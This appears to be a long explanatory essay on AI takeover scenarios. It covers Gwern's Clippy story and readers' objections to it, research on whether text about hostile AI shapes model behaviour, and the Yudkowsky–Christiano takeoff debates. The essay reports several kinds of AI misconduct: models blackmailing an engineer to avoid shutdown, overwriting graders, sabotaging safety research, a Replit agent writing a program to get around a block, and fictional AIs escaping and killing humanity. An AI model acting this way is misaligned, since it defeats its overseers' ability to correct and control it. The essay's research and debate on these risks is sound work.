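Clippy defeats humanity in less than a month, partly with tiny self-copying machines. One reader, who could follow the rest of the story, asked who builds them. Even if Clippy could design such machines from published research, making them would require new factories, which take time and physical work to build. The reader found it more plausible that an AI would take over quietly, using its money to order equipment and waiting for it to arrive. By acting openly, Clippy risks people panicking and shutting everything down.

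Another reader, PoignardAzur, thought people could close the main internet exchanges and data centres within minutes if they were willing to accept the consequences. Power stations would also soon stop once Clippy started killing people. Clippy would have to replace mines, oil rigs, pipelines and lorries with whatever robots it could build in a few days, and the robots would need electricity too.

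Gwern answered in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* that Clippy also uses nuclear war and engineered diseases, so it doesn't depend on robots to kill everyone. Shutting down the internet is harder than it sounds. Russia had spent about a decade preparing to cut itself off, with only partial success, and satellites can keep people connected. Clippy's computers need much less electricity than civilisation uses, so it has time to solve the remaining problems.

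PoignardAzur accepted that Clippy could probably kill everyone but doubted that it would survive long afterward. It would spend years rebuilding an economy from rubble, and for the first few months it would have to keep every link in its supply chain working with the robots it already had. A solar storm could destroy it.

Gwern is right about the quantity of electricity. Data centres used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's supply in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). If 5 per cent of the machines failed each year, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years. But a power station that needs fuel can stop within days or weeks if deliveries cease, even if demand for electricity is low. Clippy would have to secure some power supplies before it attacked, and it has little time for that in the story.

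If Clippy killed everyone and then failed because nobody was left to run power stations and repair machines, its failure would not help the people it had killed. The objection matters more for what an AI would choose to do. An AI that wants as much future reward as possible has a strong reason to leave people alive while it still needs them for this work. It would then have to stay hidden or be useful to them for years, which would give them more chances to notice it. If Clippy can't survive without people, acting so quickly is an even bigger mistake than Gwern suggests.

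### Where each step stands

The theft, the rented computers and the spread to a billion devices raise separate questions, so each has its own verdict here:

| Step in the story | Since 2022 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| An evolutionary search produces HQU in one night | Unchanged | A search cheap enough to leave time for training the winner |
| Training makes HQU seek reward | Stronger | A desire for reward that extends beyond the current task and leads it to seize the grader |
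| Clippy trains and runs on scattered machines | Stronger | Methods that work on small devices whose owners have not agreed to take part |
| Clippy finds flaws that people have missed | Stronger | Flaws that stay open long enough to use |
| Clippy has no serious competition in finding flaws | Weaker | Defenders who lack similar AI or are too slow to use it |
| Clippy turns stolen coins into rented computers | Unchanged | Companies that accept enormous orders without checking the customer |
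| Clippy does without people within a month | Unchanged, and the weakest step | Robots that can keep power stations, mines and factories working |

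## Can a story about a hostile AI make an AI hostile?

HQU begins to turn into Clippy after it reads an old web page about an evil AI. The Clippy story is now such a page too, and companies train language models on huge collections of web text. Several readers noticed this as soon as the story appeared in 2022.

### What readers proposed

One commenter on *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* asked whether Gwern could keep web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and archives, away from the story. The commenter also wanted the Internet Archive to remove its copies. They thought HQU's transformation was very implausible but were still a little nervous. Hiding the page would have achieved little, since the same thread contains a five-sentence summary of the plot.

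Yitz, the reader who proposed flooding the internet with stories about friendly AI, also responded to the objection that HQU copies Clippy only for the reward. Yitz suggested that the friendly AI in the stories could get an even larger reward. Another reader, mlogan, thought that HQU should try behaving well first in any case, because it could still collect Clippy's reward if it later found out that it was Clippy.

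Iceman, who wrote *Friendship is Optimal*, addressed future models directly in a comment. Iceman assured them that Clippy is "an amusing fiction" and that an AI in training is more likely to be Celest-A.I., because the internet contains more about *My Little Pony* than about paperclips. Iceman presented these claims as things everybody remembers and gave web addresses where a model could read more. Someone replied in the same style with an invented interview, dated the following year, arguing that humans are better off as ponies. A third commenter called this hate speech. The commenters were joking, but anyone who writes for future models has the same problem, because other people can add to the record too.

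### Imitation without a reward

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text about hostile AI in the training data makes a model more likely to act that way. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Suppose its training text includes 100 passages in which someone is about to switch off an AI, and the AI resists in 80 of them. If the model is given a similar passage to continue, it will probably write that the AI resists. This is harmless in a story, but it could cause harm if the model is controlling an email account and the passage describes the model's own situation.

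HQU also predicts what Clippy would do, but it adopts the plan because it expects an enormous reward. A model that only imitates could act like Clippy without having a goal or comparing rewards. Yitz's original proposal would therefore work better on an imitator than on HQU. Adding 300 passages in which the AI accepts being switched off would reduce the share of examples that show resistance from 80 per cent to 20.

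In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner worried that a model trained to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals would become more likely to adopt such goals. Some readers replied that any capable AI would find out about deception anyway. Turner answered that his concern was the model's own tendency to deceive, which text describing AIs as deceivers might strengthen, and not its knowledge of deception.

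Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on small ones, and then persuade a large company to try the best remedy, such as removing the text or adding more text about AIs that behave well. One commenter doubted part of his evidence, which linked a model's talk of self-preservation to a passage about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The commenter thought the next most influential passage suggested that a model could understand self-preservation without any fiction about AI. Turner said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical".

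### Who is the assistant?

Three months after Turner, nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025) gave a fuller account of why a model might take its character from such text. After pretraining, a model can continue a text in almost any voice. Its makers then train it to speak as one character, a helpful AI assistant. But they started from a very sparse description, so the model has to fill in much of the character's personality, partly from what people write about language models.

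Later training that rewards good behaviour may not undo the effect of text about hostile AI. A reader of nostalgebraist's essay pointed out that many different characters would behave well during training, including a deceptive one waiting for its chance. On this reading, the text influences which of these characters the model ends up with. That would be hard to detect, since they all give the same answers in training.

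In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist complained that people describe the ways an AI could go wrong in great detail but treat its virtues as an afterthought. The proposed remedy was to describe the AI that people hope for just as vividly, which did not require anyone to stop voicing their worries. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with nearly all of the essay, but not with the idea that talking about future alignment problems has a substantial effect. He had recently supervised an experiment on a similar question.

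### Documents about cheating

For that experiment, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of invented documents. One set described a world in which Claude always cheats for reward when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set showed a model cheating. The "always" set came to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the "never" set to 92 million. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating:

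| | No added documents | "Never cheats" documents | "Always cheats" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model: cheated | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku: cheated | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Largest model: reasoned about getting reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku: reasoned about getting reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The "always" documents roughly doubled the rate of cheating, although one other model in the series did not cheat more. Much of this cheating was mild, such as exaggerating a phone's merits when the user had asked for a persuasive review. In a more serious test, Haiku could overwrite the program that graded its code. It tried to in 0.09 per cent of cases with the "always" documents and 0.02 per cent without them.

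Later training removed most of the effect. Several versions of the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant reduced attempts to overwrite the grading program to about zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one version, where deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. Milder cheating stayed slightly above normal, though in some cases the difference was too small to be sure it was real.

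But the documents could affect what a model learned next. Hu and colleagues took models that showed almost no reward-seeking after later training and trained them again on tasks where cheating earned reward. All of them learned to cheat. The models trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others, so the earlier training had left a tendency that ordinary tests missed.

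### Adding and removing text about AI

Hu's models received their documents all at once, at the end of pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, mixed such text into pretraining from the start. They compared four small language models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and about 550 billion tokens of training text. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, in which AIs made either harmful or good choices in high-stakes situations. These documents included research papers, news articles and science fiction.

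The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. In one, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For about two-thirds of the questions, the researchers had written thousands of training documents about similar situations. They wrote none for the rest, to see whether the effect would spread. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any later training:

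| What the model had read | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the harmful action half the time. With the documents about harmful AI, a model went from choosing it slightly less than half the time to about half, and its answers to the other questions didn't change. The documents about good AI had a far larger effect, which also appeared on the other questions.

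Removing text about AI also helped, but this does not show that stories about hostile AI were to blame. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, including neutral and favourable writing about AI. The filtered model may have chosen differently because it knew less about AI in general.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models on about two million example conversations, followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with added documents about good AI. The model trained with extra documents about harmful AI now did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier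 for later training to correct. The harmful effect lasted in some versions where they added the documents nearer the end of pretraining.

Timing mattered for the good documents too. Adding half a billion tokens of them in the last 1 per cent of pretraining reduced harmful choices to 15.2 per cent after later training, without the extra instruction. Spreading about ten times as many tokens over the whole of pretraining reduced them to 13.2 per cent. A company could therefore get most of the benefit without training a new model from scratch. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

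In some of these experiments, the good examples included stories from a collection of hundreds of thousands that a group called Hyperstition had put together. Yitz had proposed something close to this four years earlier, but the researchers gave the stories directly to the model without having to flood the internet with them.

The models were much weaker than leading systems, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily. According to a forum post on *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless, unrelated material moved the finished models back towards the rates they had shown before the later correction.

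### Fiction in Claude's training

Anthropic has tested stories on much stronger models. In 2025, it reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude Opus 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. Most of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test let the model use tools. They concluded that when Claude faced a situation its safety training had not covered, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In one of their tests, Claude also behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

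The researchers thought that the model had "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. Anthropic was firmer in public. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company attributed the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The experiments don't establish this, because nobody trained a Claude without the science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail people. The researchers added stories about AI behaving well, which could help whatever caused the bad behaviour.

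Stories about well-behaved AIs helped reduce misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Training a model on a large set of these stories, together with other documents about the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to a set of documents already in use made blackmail and similar misconduct between 1.3 and 3 times less common than with the documents alone.

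None of these 12,000 stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. The stories showed the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and often gave it good mental habits, such as staying calm under criticism. The researchers don't know whether those habits mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

Training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas also reduced harmful behaviour, from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent across three tests. This may have been more efficient than training on stories about AI, which ran to tens of millions of tokens, but the experiments started from different models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

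The improvement from the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models kept getting better. But that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

### When training rewards something else

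Critics told the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that its scenario might bring about the hostile AI it warned of. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that later training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also seems to share its makers' interest in animal welfare, an interest most people who write on the internet don't share. Hu's experiment was the best evidence against the group's view, but most of the effect disappeared after later training.

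The group also expects dangerous goals to come from reward. Companies increasingly train models to succeed at hard tasks, and a model can learn to treat every rule as an obstacle without training on stories about evil robots. The group cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that was told not to change a certain file but tried to anyway. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to talk users into changing the file themselves. Later experiments with o3, in which reinforcement learning made a model more sensitive to its grader, support this part of the objection.

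A reader of the AI Futures Project post answered that an AI may still fall back on characters from the text it was first trained on when a situation is very unlike its later training. Anthropic explains the blackmail in much the same way. If this explanation is right, a chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence of what the model would do in a new and extreme situation, such as a chance to escape.

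What a model reads and what it is rewarded for can also combine to shape its behaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* summarises an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research and pretend that its goals were better than they were.

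The researchers repeated the training with one added line telling the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The explanation given in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) is that the model had learned in pretraining to associate cheating with bad AIs, so when it cheated, it took on the rest of the character. The added line weakened this effect by giving the cheating an innocent meaning. The explanation resembles the step where HQU sees its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy.

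After standard corrective training, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when programming, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Qureshi describes a similar result from the researcher Owain Evans. A model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes behaved well in general, but became hostile when a prompt mentioned the sea. A model that does well in tests after later training may therefore still misbehave on subjects the testers did not try.

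None of these experiments compares two fully trained leading models, one with hostile stories in its training data and one without. The measured harm from adding such text is small and mostly fades with later training, though it can resurface. The benefit of adding good examples is larger and has lasted better.

### The cost of keeping quiet

A single story is a tiny part of a model's training data. In Tice's experiment, the added documents made up 1 per cent of the text, or about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of pretraining. That is as much as 375,000 stories of 10,000 words each, and even that much text about harmful AI had little effect. A story might matter more if a model had a reason to identify with its main character. An expert who spoke to the AI Futures Project was more worried about research papers that describe misbehaviour by a specific, named model, because a later model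 might take itself to be that model.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agreed with Turner's argument but feared that people would use it to silence anyone who discussed the risks. In the comments on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, he asked for a disclaimer. Turner first refused, then added one that told readers to intervene on AI training, not on human conversations. He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. *Consider keeping your threat models private* takes a middle position, advising people to limit public discussion of dangers that are especially new, hard to guess or catastrophic, and to share the rest openly.

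Removing the text from training also has a drawback. Raemon, a commenter, wanted to use slightly superhuman AI to help align much stronger systems, and couldn't see how it would do this without knowing how alignment fails. Tice's results suggest that the AI may not need to be ignorant of such failures, since many of the documents about good AI describe a harmful option and explain why the AI rejects it.

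Another commenter argued that silence about hostile AI would have been best only if writing about it were the only human text that could make an AI hostile, and only if everyone had kept silent. If no human text can make an AI hostile, the writing did no harm. If text that doesn't mention AI can also do so, people need to discuss the danger in order to avoid it. The condition that everyone keep silent had already failed by 1968, when *2001: A Space Odyssey* depicted a hostile AI.

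## How did the early authors and their critics revise the picture?

One side of the 2008 debate had expected a seed AI and the other a human brain copied into software, but by 2017 nobody had built either. The best new systems were neural networks that learned from huge numbers of examples, and both sides had to decide what their old arguments implied about these systems.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. After three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games, it was stronger than any person. It was also simpler than its predecessors because it used one neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, while they had used a separate network for each task.

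In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had thought that a capable AI would owe most of its ability to accumulated knowledge. People had worked out Go tactics over centuries, and the program improved when its makers discarded all of that knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI to need parts from many companies, yet one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simpler design.

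The speed of progress in Go impressed Yudkowsky most. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that there was little point in playing them. No program had redesigned itself along the way, so he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He hadn't predicted this either, and had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

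In 2008, he had expected fast growth mainly because of self-improvement, but now he had an example of fast growth without it, at least in one game.

Hanson answered that he had never doubted that AI could improve quickly at a narrow task. He was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and programmers spend much of their effort managing that complexity. Hanson didn't expect anyone to find a simple tool that would remove that work. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

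A reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if AI systems kept getting more capable for years without getting more complex. Language models have come fairly close to doing this. Their makers have mostly enlarged one basic design and trained it on more data, and a single network can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. Hanson's estimate of centuries looks far too long.

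But language models differ from AlphaGo Zero in other respects. They start from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson thought mattered. Several companies have also built similarly capable models, so no laboratory has pulled ahead as DeepMind did in Go.

### Christiano's test

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would transform the world but disagreed about what would happen just beforehand. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

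An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years, it must grow by about 19 per cent a year. If growth starts at 3 per cent and then doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24 and 48 per cent, output more than doubles over those four years, before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth instead quadruples every year, to 12, 48 and then 192 per cent, output rises by only about 76 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

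A "slow" takeoff can go from ordinary growth to a doubling economy in about six years. Christiano called this slow in contrast to a takeoff lasting hours or weeks. He thought AI would change the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems would already be doing so before anyone built a superintelligence.

His main argument was that somebody will build and use a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly good one. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the economy, and made a fortune. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it.

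Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample, the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, and it was selecting for other things when it happened to produce an animal that could. AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

The historical record gives him some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* judges that large, sudden jumps in technological progress are rare. But it treats separately the cases where something goes from not working at all to working, which include several of Yudkowsky's examples, such as the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor.

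Kokotajlo looked for past growth spurts that would fail a scaled-up version of Christiano's test. One that came close began around 1300. World output doubled in the next 300 years, though it had not doubled over the previous 1,200. The case doesn't strictly qualify, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, which makes this a poor model for growth driven by a new technology.

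### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay that September. Yudkowsky first answered it passage by passage, and then the two debated it in a chat.

Yudkowsky rejected the inference that similar technologies have similar effects. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. No currency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He returned to the nuclear reactor, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different outcomes. He agreed that a mediocre self-improver might come before a great one, but perhaps only by a month or an hour.

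He also thought world output was the wrong thing to watch. In his view, laws and bureaucracy hold back the economy more than a lack of intelligence does. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but then had to wait for permission to sell it. So he expected output to keep growing at about its usual rate until an AI killed everyone. If he is right, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, but nobody could use the test as a warning.

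Christiano preferred to ask how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole. He expected that when AI overtook human researchers, it would be contributing about as much as they were, and at roughly the pace they had already set. The first doubling of the field's speed might take a year, the next six months and the next three months. This series resembles Yudkowsky's example of chip designers who run on their own chips. It also grows without limit, in this case within two years. Christiano thinks this acceleration begins in a large industry that already depends on AI, while Yudkowsky thinks it begins in what he called a "weird powerful prototype" that hardly anyone has used.

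Christiano predicted investment in AI much more accurately than Yudkowsky. He expected trillions of dollars of investment and a rush for chips that would drive up the price of everything needed to make them. Yudkowsky said this picture sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI, and their orders have made memory chips scarce and expensive.

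He did worse on the details. He guessed that AI companies' revenues would probably be in the trillions by then, but they are far from that. He expected competitors to erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips, but Nvidia still keeps more than half its revenue as profit. He suggested that the coding tools of 2021 might soon earn up to $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have brought them to about $160 million by 2025. Late that year, Anthropic announced that its coding tool was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year.

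World output, meanwhile, is growing far too slowly to double in four years. The test hasn't yet ruled for either man.

Yudkowsky made fewer forecasts that anyone could check. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding tools stagnated for five years, or if they made a massive leap within two. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not claim either outcome as support for his view, since the view allowed for both. Yudkowsky replied that he could say more about what happens once AI is far beyond us than about the turbulent period before it. That may honestly describe what he knew, but it leaves critics little to test while testing is still possible.

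### A bet on mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one bet, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent, that by 2025 an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high, a gold medal would count as one bit of evidence in his favour, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won, that person should trust Christiano only about 10 per cent more than Yudkowsky.

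In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost. He had written that such a result might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, though by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems.

Both models failed to solve the sixth problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the other five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Christiano had also warned that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in AI for mathematics. The result is decent evidence that he expected capable AI too late, but weaker evidence about how suddenly AI will pass human ability once it gets close.

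Yudkowsky's and Christiano's overall positions were closer than their exchange suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Drexler's research tools

Eric Drexler, the engineer whose ideas about nanotechnology the early seed AI writers had relied on, revised the idea of self-improvement differently. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he kept the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI, but dropped the assumption that a single system improves itself.

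AI research consists of many tasks, including collecting data, proposing designs, writing code, running the training and testing the results. A company could automate each task with a separate tool. A better coding tool would speed up work on all the others, including the one that proposes designs, and better designs would lead to better coding tools. The research operation as a whole would improve recursively, without any program having to understand itself or want to become more intelligent.

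The systems that such a process produces can be quite limited. A translation service, for example, doesn't need information about how its makers built it. Drexler therefore expected people to get the benefits of very capable AI from a wide collection of services, without building a single agent that pursues its own goals. In the original picture, the program that improves itself is also the one that might take over, but Drexler showed that these don't have to be the same program.

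Drexler's account of the loop has held up well, but his account of its separate parts less so. He did not show that people would keep them apart. A single general assistant is more convenient than a thousand narrow tools, and companies have mostly built general models that can do many steps of a research project themselves. They often run thousands of copies at once, each on a different piece of the work, but the copies share the same training and may share the same faults.

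### "Not 'expect seed AI'"

By 2022, people at OpenAI and elsewhere were asking why MIRI had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, answered in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), which Rob Bensinger wrote up from Soares's outline. They say critics have forgotten what the argument was for. In their view, its important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve until it leaves humans far behind, not that people should expect seed AI.

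The early authors say they aimed the argument at the mistakes of its day. Many people thought that AI was impossible, or that it would never get far beyond us. Kurzweil seemed to expect Moore's law to continue at the same pace even after AIs joined the research. Hanson thought the power lay in human culture as a whole, which he believed no single mind could outrun. Self-improvement was a good reply to all of them because it set a minimum for how capable AI would become. An AI that could do AI research wouldn't stop at our level, whatever else it could do.

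They call this a "super conservative" argument and think events have vindicated it. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, far surpassed people at several board games without redesigning itself. They now think developers might stumble into an AI that could invent deadly nanotechnology before it could understand its own tangled workings. In that case, self-improvement would come too late to matter. They still think it quite possible that self-improvement will play an important part early on.

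The post also admits that MIRI's staff were slow to see how far neural networks might go, and it gives more credit to people such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who made narrow predictions early and got them right. In January 2015, Soares put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to general AI at between 10 and 40 per cent. He says he and Yudkowsky changed their minds substantially over the following year or so, after AlphaGo.

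Soares and his colleagues had a reason to expect something else. In 2003 neural networks worked badly, as did every other approach to AI, so it was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who understood it could then write a small, clean program and let it take over the hard work. Instead, researchers learned to produce intelligence without understanding it very well.

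### What the early texts show

Soares joined the field in 2013 or 2014 and says he wasn't there in 2008. His account is a reconstruction, so it needs checking against what people wrote at the time.

Yudkowsky never meant programmers to type in everything an AI knew, and he thought a software mind had advantages besides self-improvement.

But the seed AI was the default scenario of *Creating Friendly AI*, and Yudkowsky had set a target date for building one. A commenter on Soares and Bensinger's post also objected that the seed AI was more than a debating point, citing evidence from later years. Around 2006, the Singularity Institute was asking on its website for money to create a self-improving AI, which it called "a Singularity seed". In 2011, Yudkowsky jokingly called the organisation the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions", then described the small team in a basement.

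The post describes Yudkowsky's position in 2008 better than his position in 2001. By the time of his debate with Hanson, his case no longer depended on his own design, though the institute still hoped to build a seed AI. It would be fair to say that the general argument survives the failure of the seed AI plan, but not that the plan was never central.

### Why would AI be so good at AI research?

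Christiano replied in the comments that the post left out the main disagreement. Everyone, including Hanson, accepted that AI would eventually do AI research. He wanted to know why it would become unusually good at that before it became good at other things.

Improving AI is one human activity among many. If AI reaches human level in general, it should surpass people at AI research at roughly the same time as at other tasks, though it will surpass them at some tasks earlier and others later. Christiano roughly guessed that AI would be better than people at 15 to 60 per cent of tasks before it was better at AI research. By then, AI would be a huge industry. When AI had doubled the pace of AI research, he expected similar systems to be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, and more likely about a trillion.

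Christiano thought Yudkowsky had once expected a special sense for code to make an AI a far better programmer than its general intelligence suggested. He pointed out that the models that had learned to program worked in much the same way as people, using the same languages and tools.

He was right about the method. But programming did turn out to be one of the first kinds of skilled work that language models could do well, partly because there was so much code to train on and it is easy to check whether a program runs. That gives AI an early advantage in part of AI research, though for different reasons than Yudkowsky gave. AI research also involves choosing which experiments are worth running, and being good at code doesn't guarantee being good at that.

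Christiano also disliked the idea of a critical value of *k*, arguing that even a weak system can bring more improvements than it took to build it. He thought the important question was whether each round takes a decade or a day, and that one could estimate this from the speed of ordinary research. Another commenter objected that nobody had yet shown that self-improvement brings the returns a hard takeoff needs.

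In his replies, Soares went beyond the concessions in the post. He said his disagreement with Christiano did not rest mainly on recursive self-improvement. He expected AI to cross some threshold of generality, as our ancestors did and chimpanzees didn't, and then become capable in many sciences at once. An AI might reach this point before it could improve itself, especially since a huge opaque network is harder to redesign than a clean program. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had sometimes failed to distinguish the two thresholds, and apologised for the confusion.

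The argument now depends mostly on a single example, evolution. Evolution shows that a modest change in a brain can enormously increase what an animal can do. It doesn't show that AI training will produce a similar jump, and Christiano had already offered another explanation for the one in evolution. Money and effort are also at stake. If powerful AI grows gradually out of today's models, then making today's models behave well is a good way to prepare, but if there is a threshold in between, what people learn before it may not hold after it.

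### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AIs without being able to choose what the AIs end up wanting, and that a superintelligence with strange goals would kill everyone.

Its middle chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic. Sable thinks in a private code of numbers instead of English and does better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic leaves it working overnight on famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky had also used in his 2001 example. During the night, Sable thinks of ways to get what it wants. It later copies itself out of the company, acquires money and helpers, and releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on Sable.

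Sable is much closer to Gwern's HQU than to the seed AI of 2001. Nobody designed its parts, and it makes its decisive advance on a night when nobody is following its thoughts. For most of the story it also avoids creating a smarter successor, because it can't be sure the successor would share its aims. Clippy trains a successor within a week and never seems to worry about whether it will share its aims. Self-improvement started the takeoff in Yudkowsky's early work, but in Sable's story it comes near the end, when Sable has already beaten humanity.

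Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected in her review that the book's case still depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities. The book says people will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe, and that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over. This makes sense if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in one leap, but if it improves step by step, people can learn from each generation and correct the next. The early writers had argued at length for the leap, and Collier thought the book relied on it without repeating the argument.

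The authors answer that the problem exists at any speed. At some point there will be a first AI that could kill everyone if it tried. People can learn from failures before then, but a failure afterwards would kill everyone. The authors compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't repair after launch.

This is true, but the speed of improvement also affects how useful the tests are. If the first dangerous AI is only slightly more capable than the last harmless one, evidence from the harmless one should mostly apply to the dangerous one. Collier is right that a gradual rise in capability would improve our chances.

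Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 exchange contains a better defence. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because it would probably be caught, but an AI that can hide everything has no such reason. On this view, a small gain in ability can completely change the AI's behaviour, so gradual improvement can still lead to a sudden betrayal. The argument doesn't require a hard takeoff or any self-improvement. It does assume that the AI already has the wrong goals and understands its position, and people can look for both in weaker models.

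### What trained models undercut

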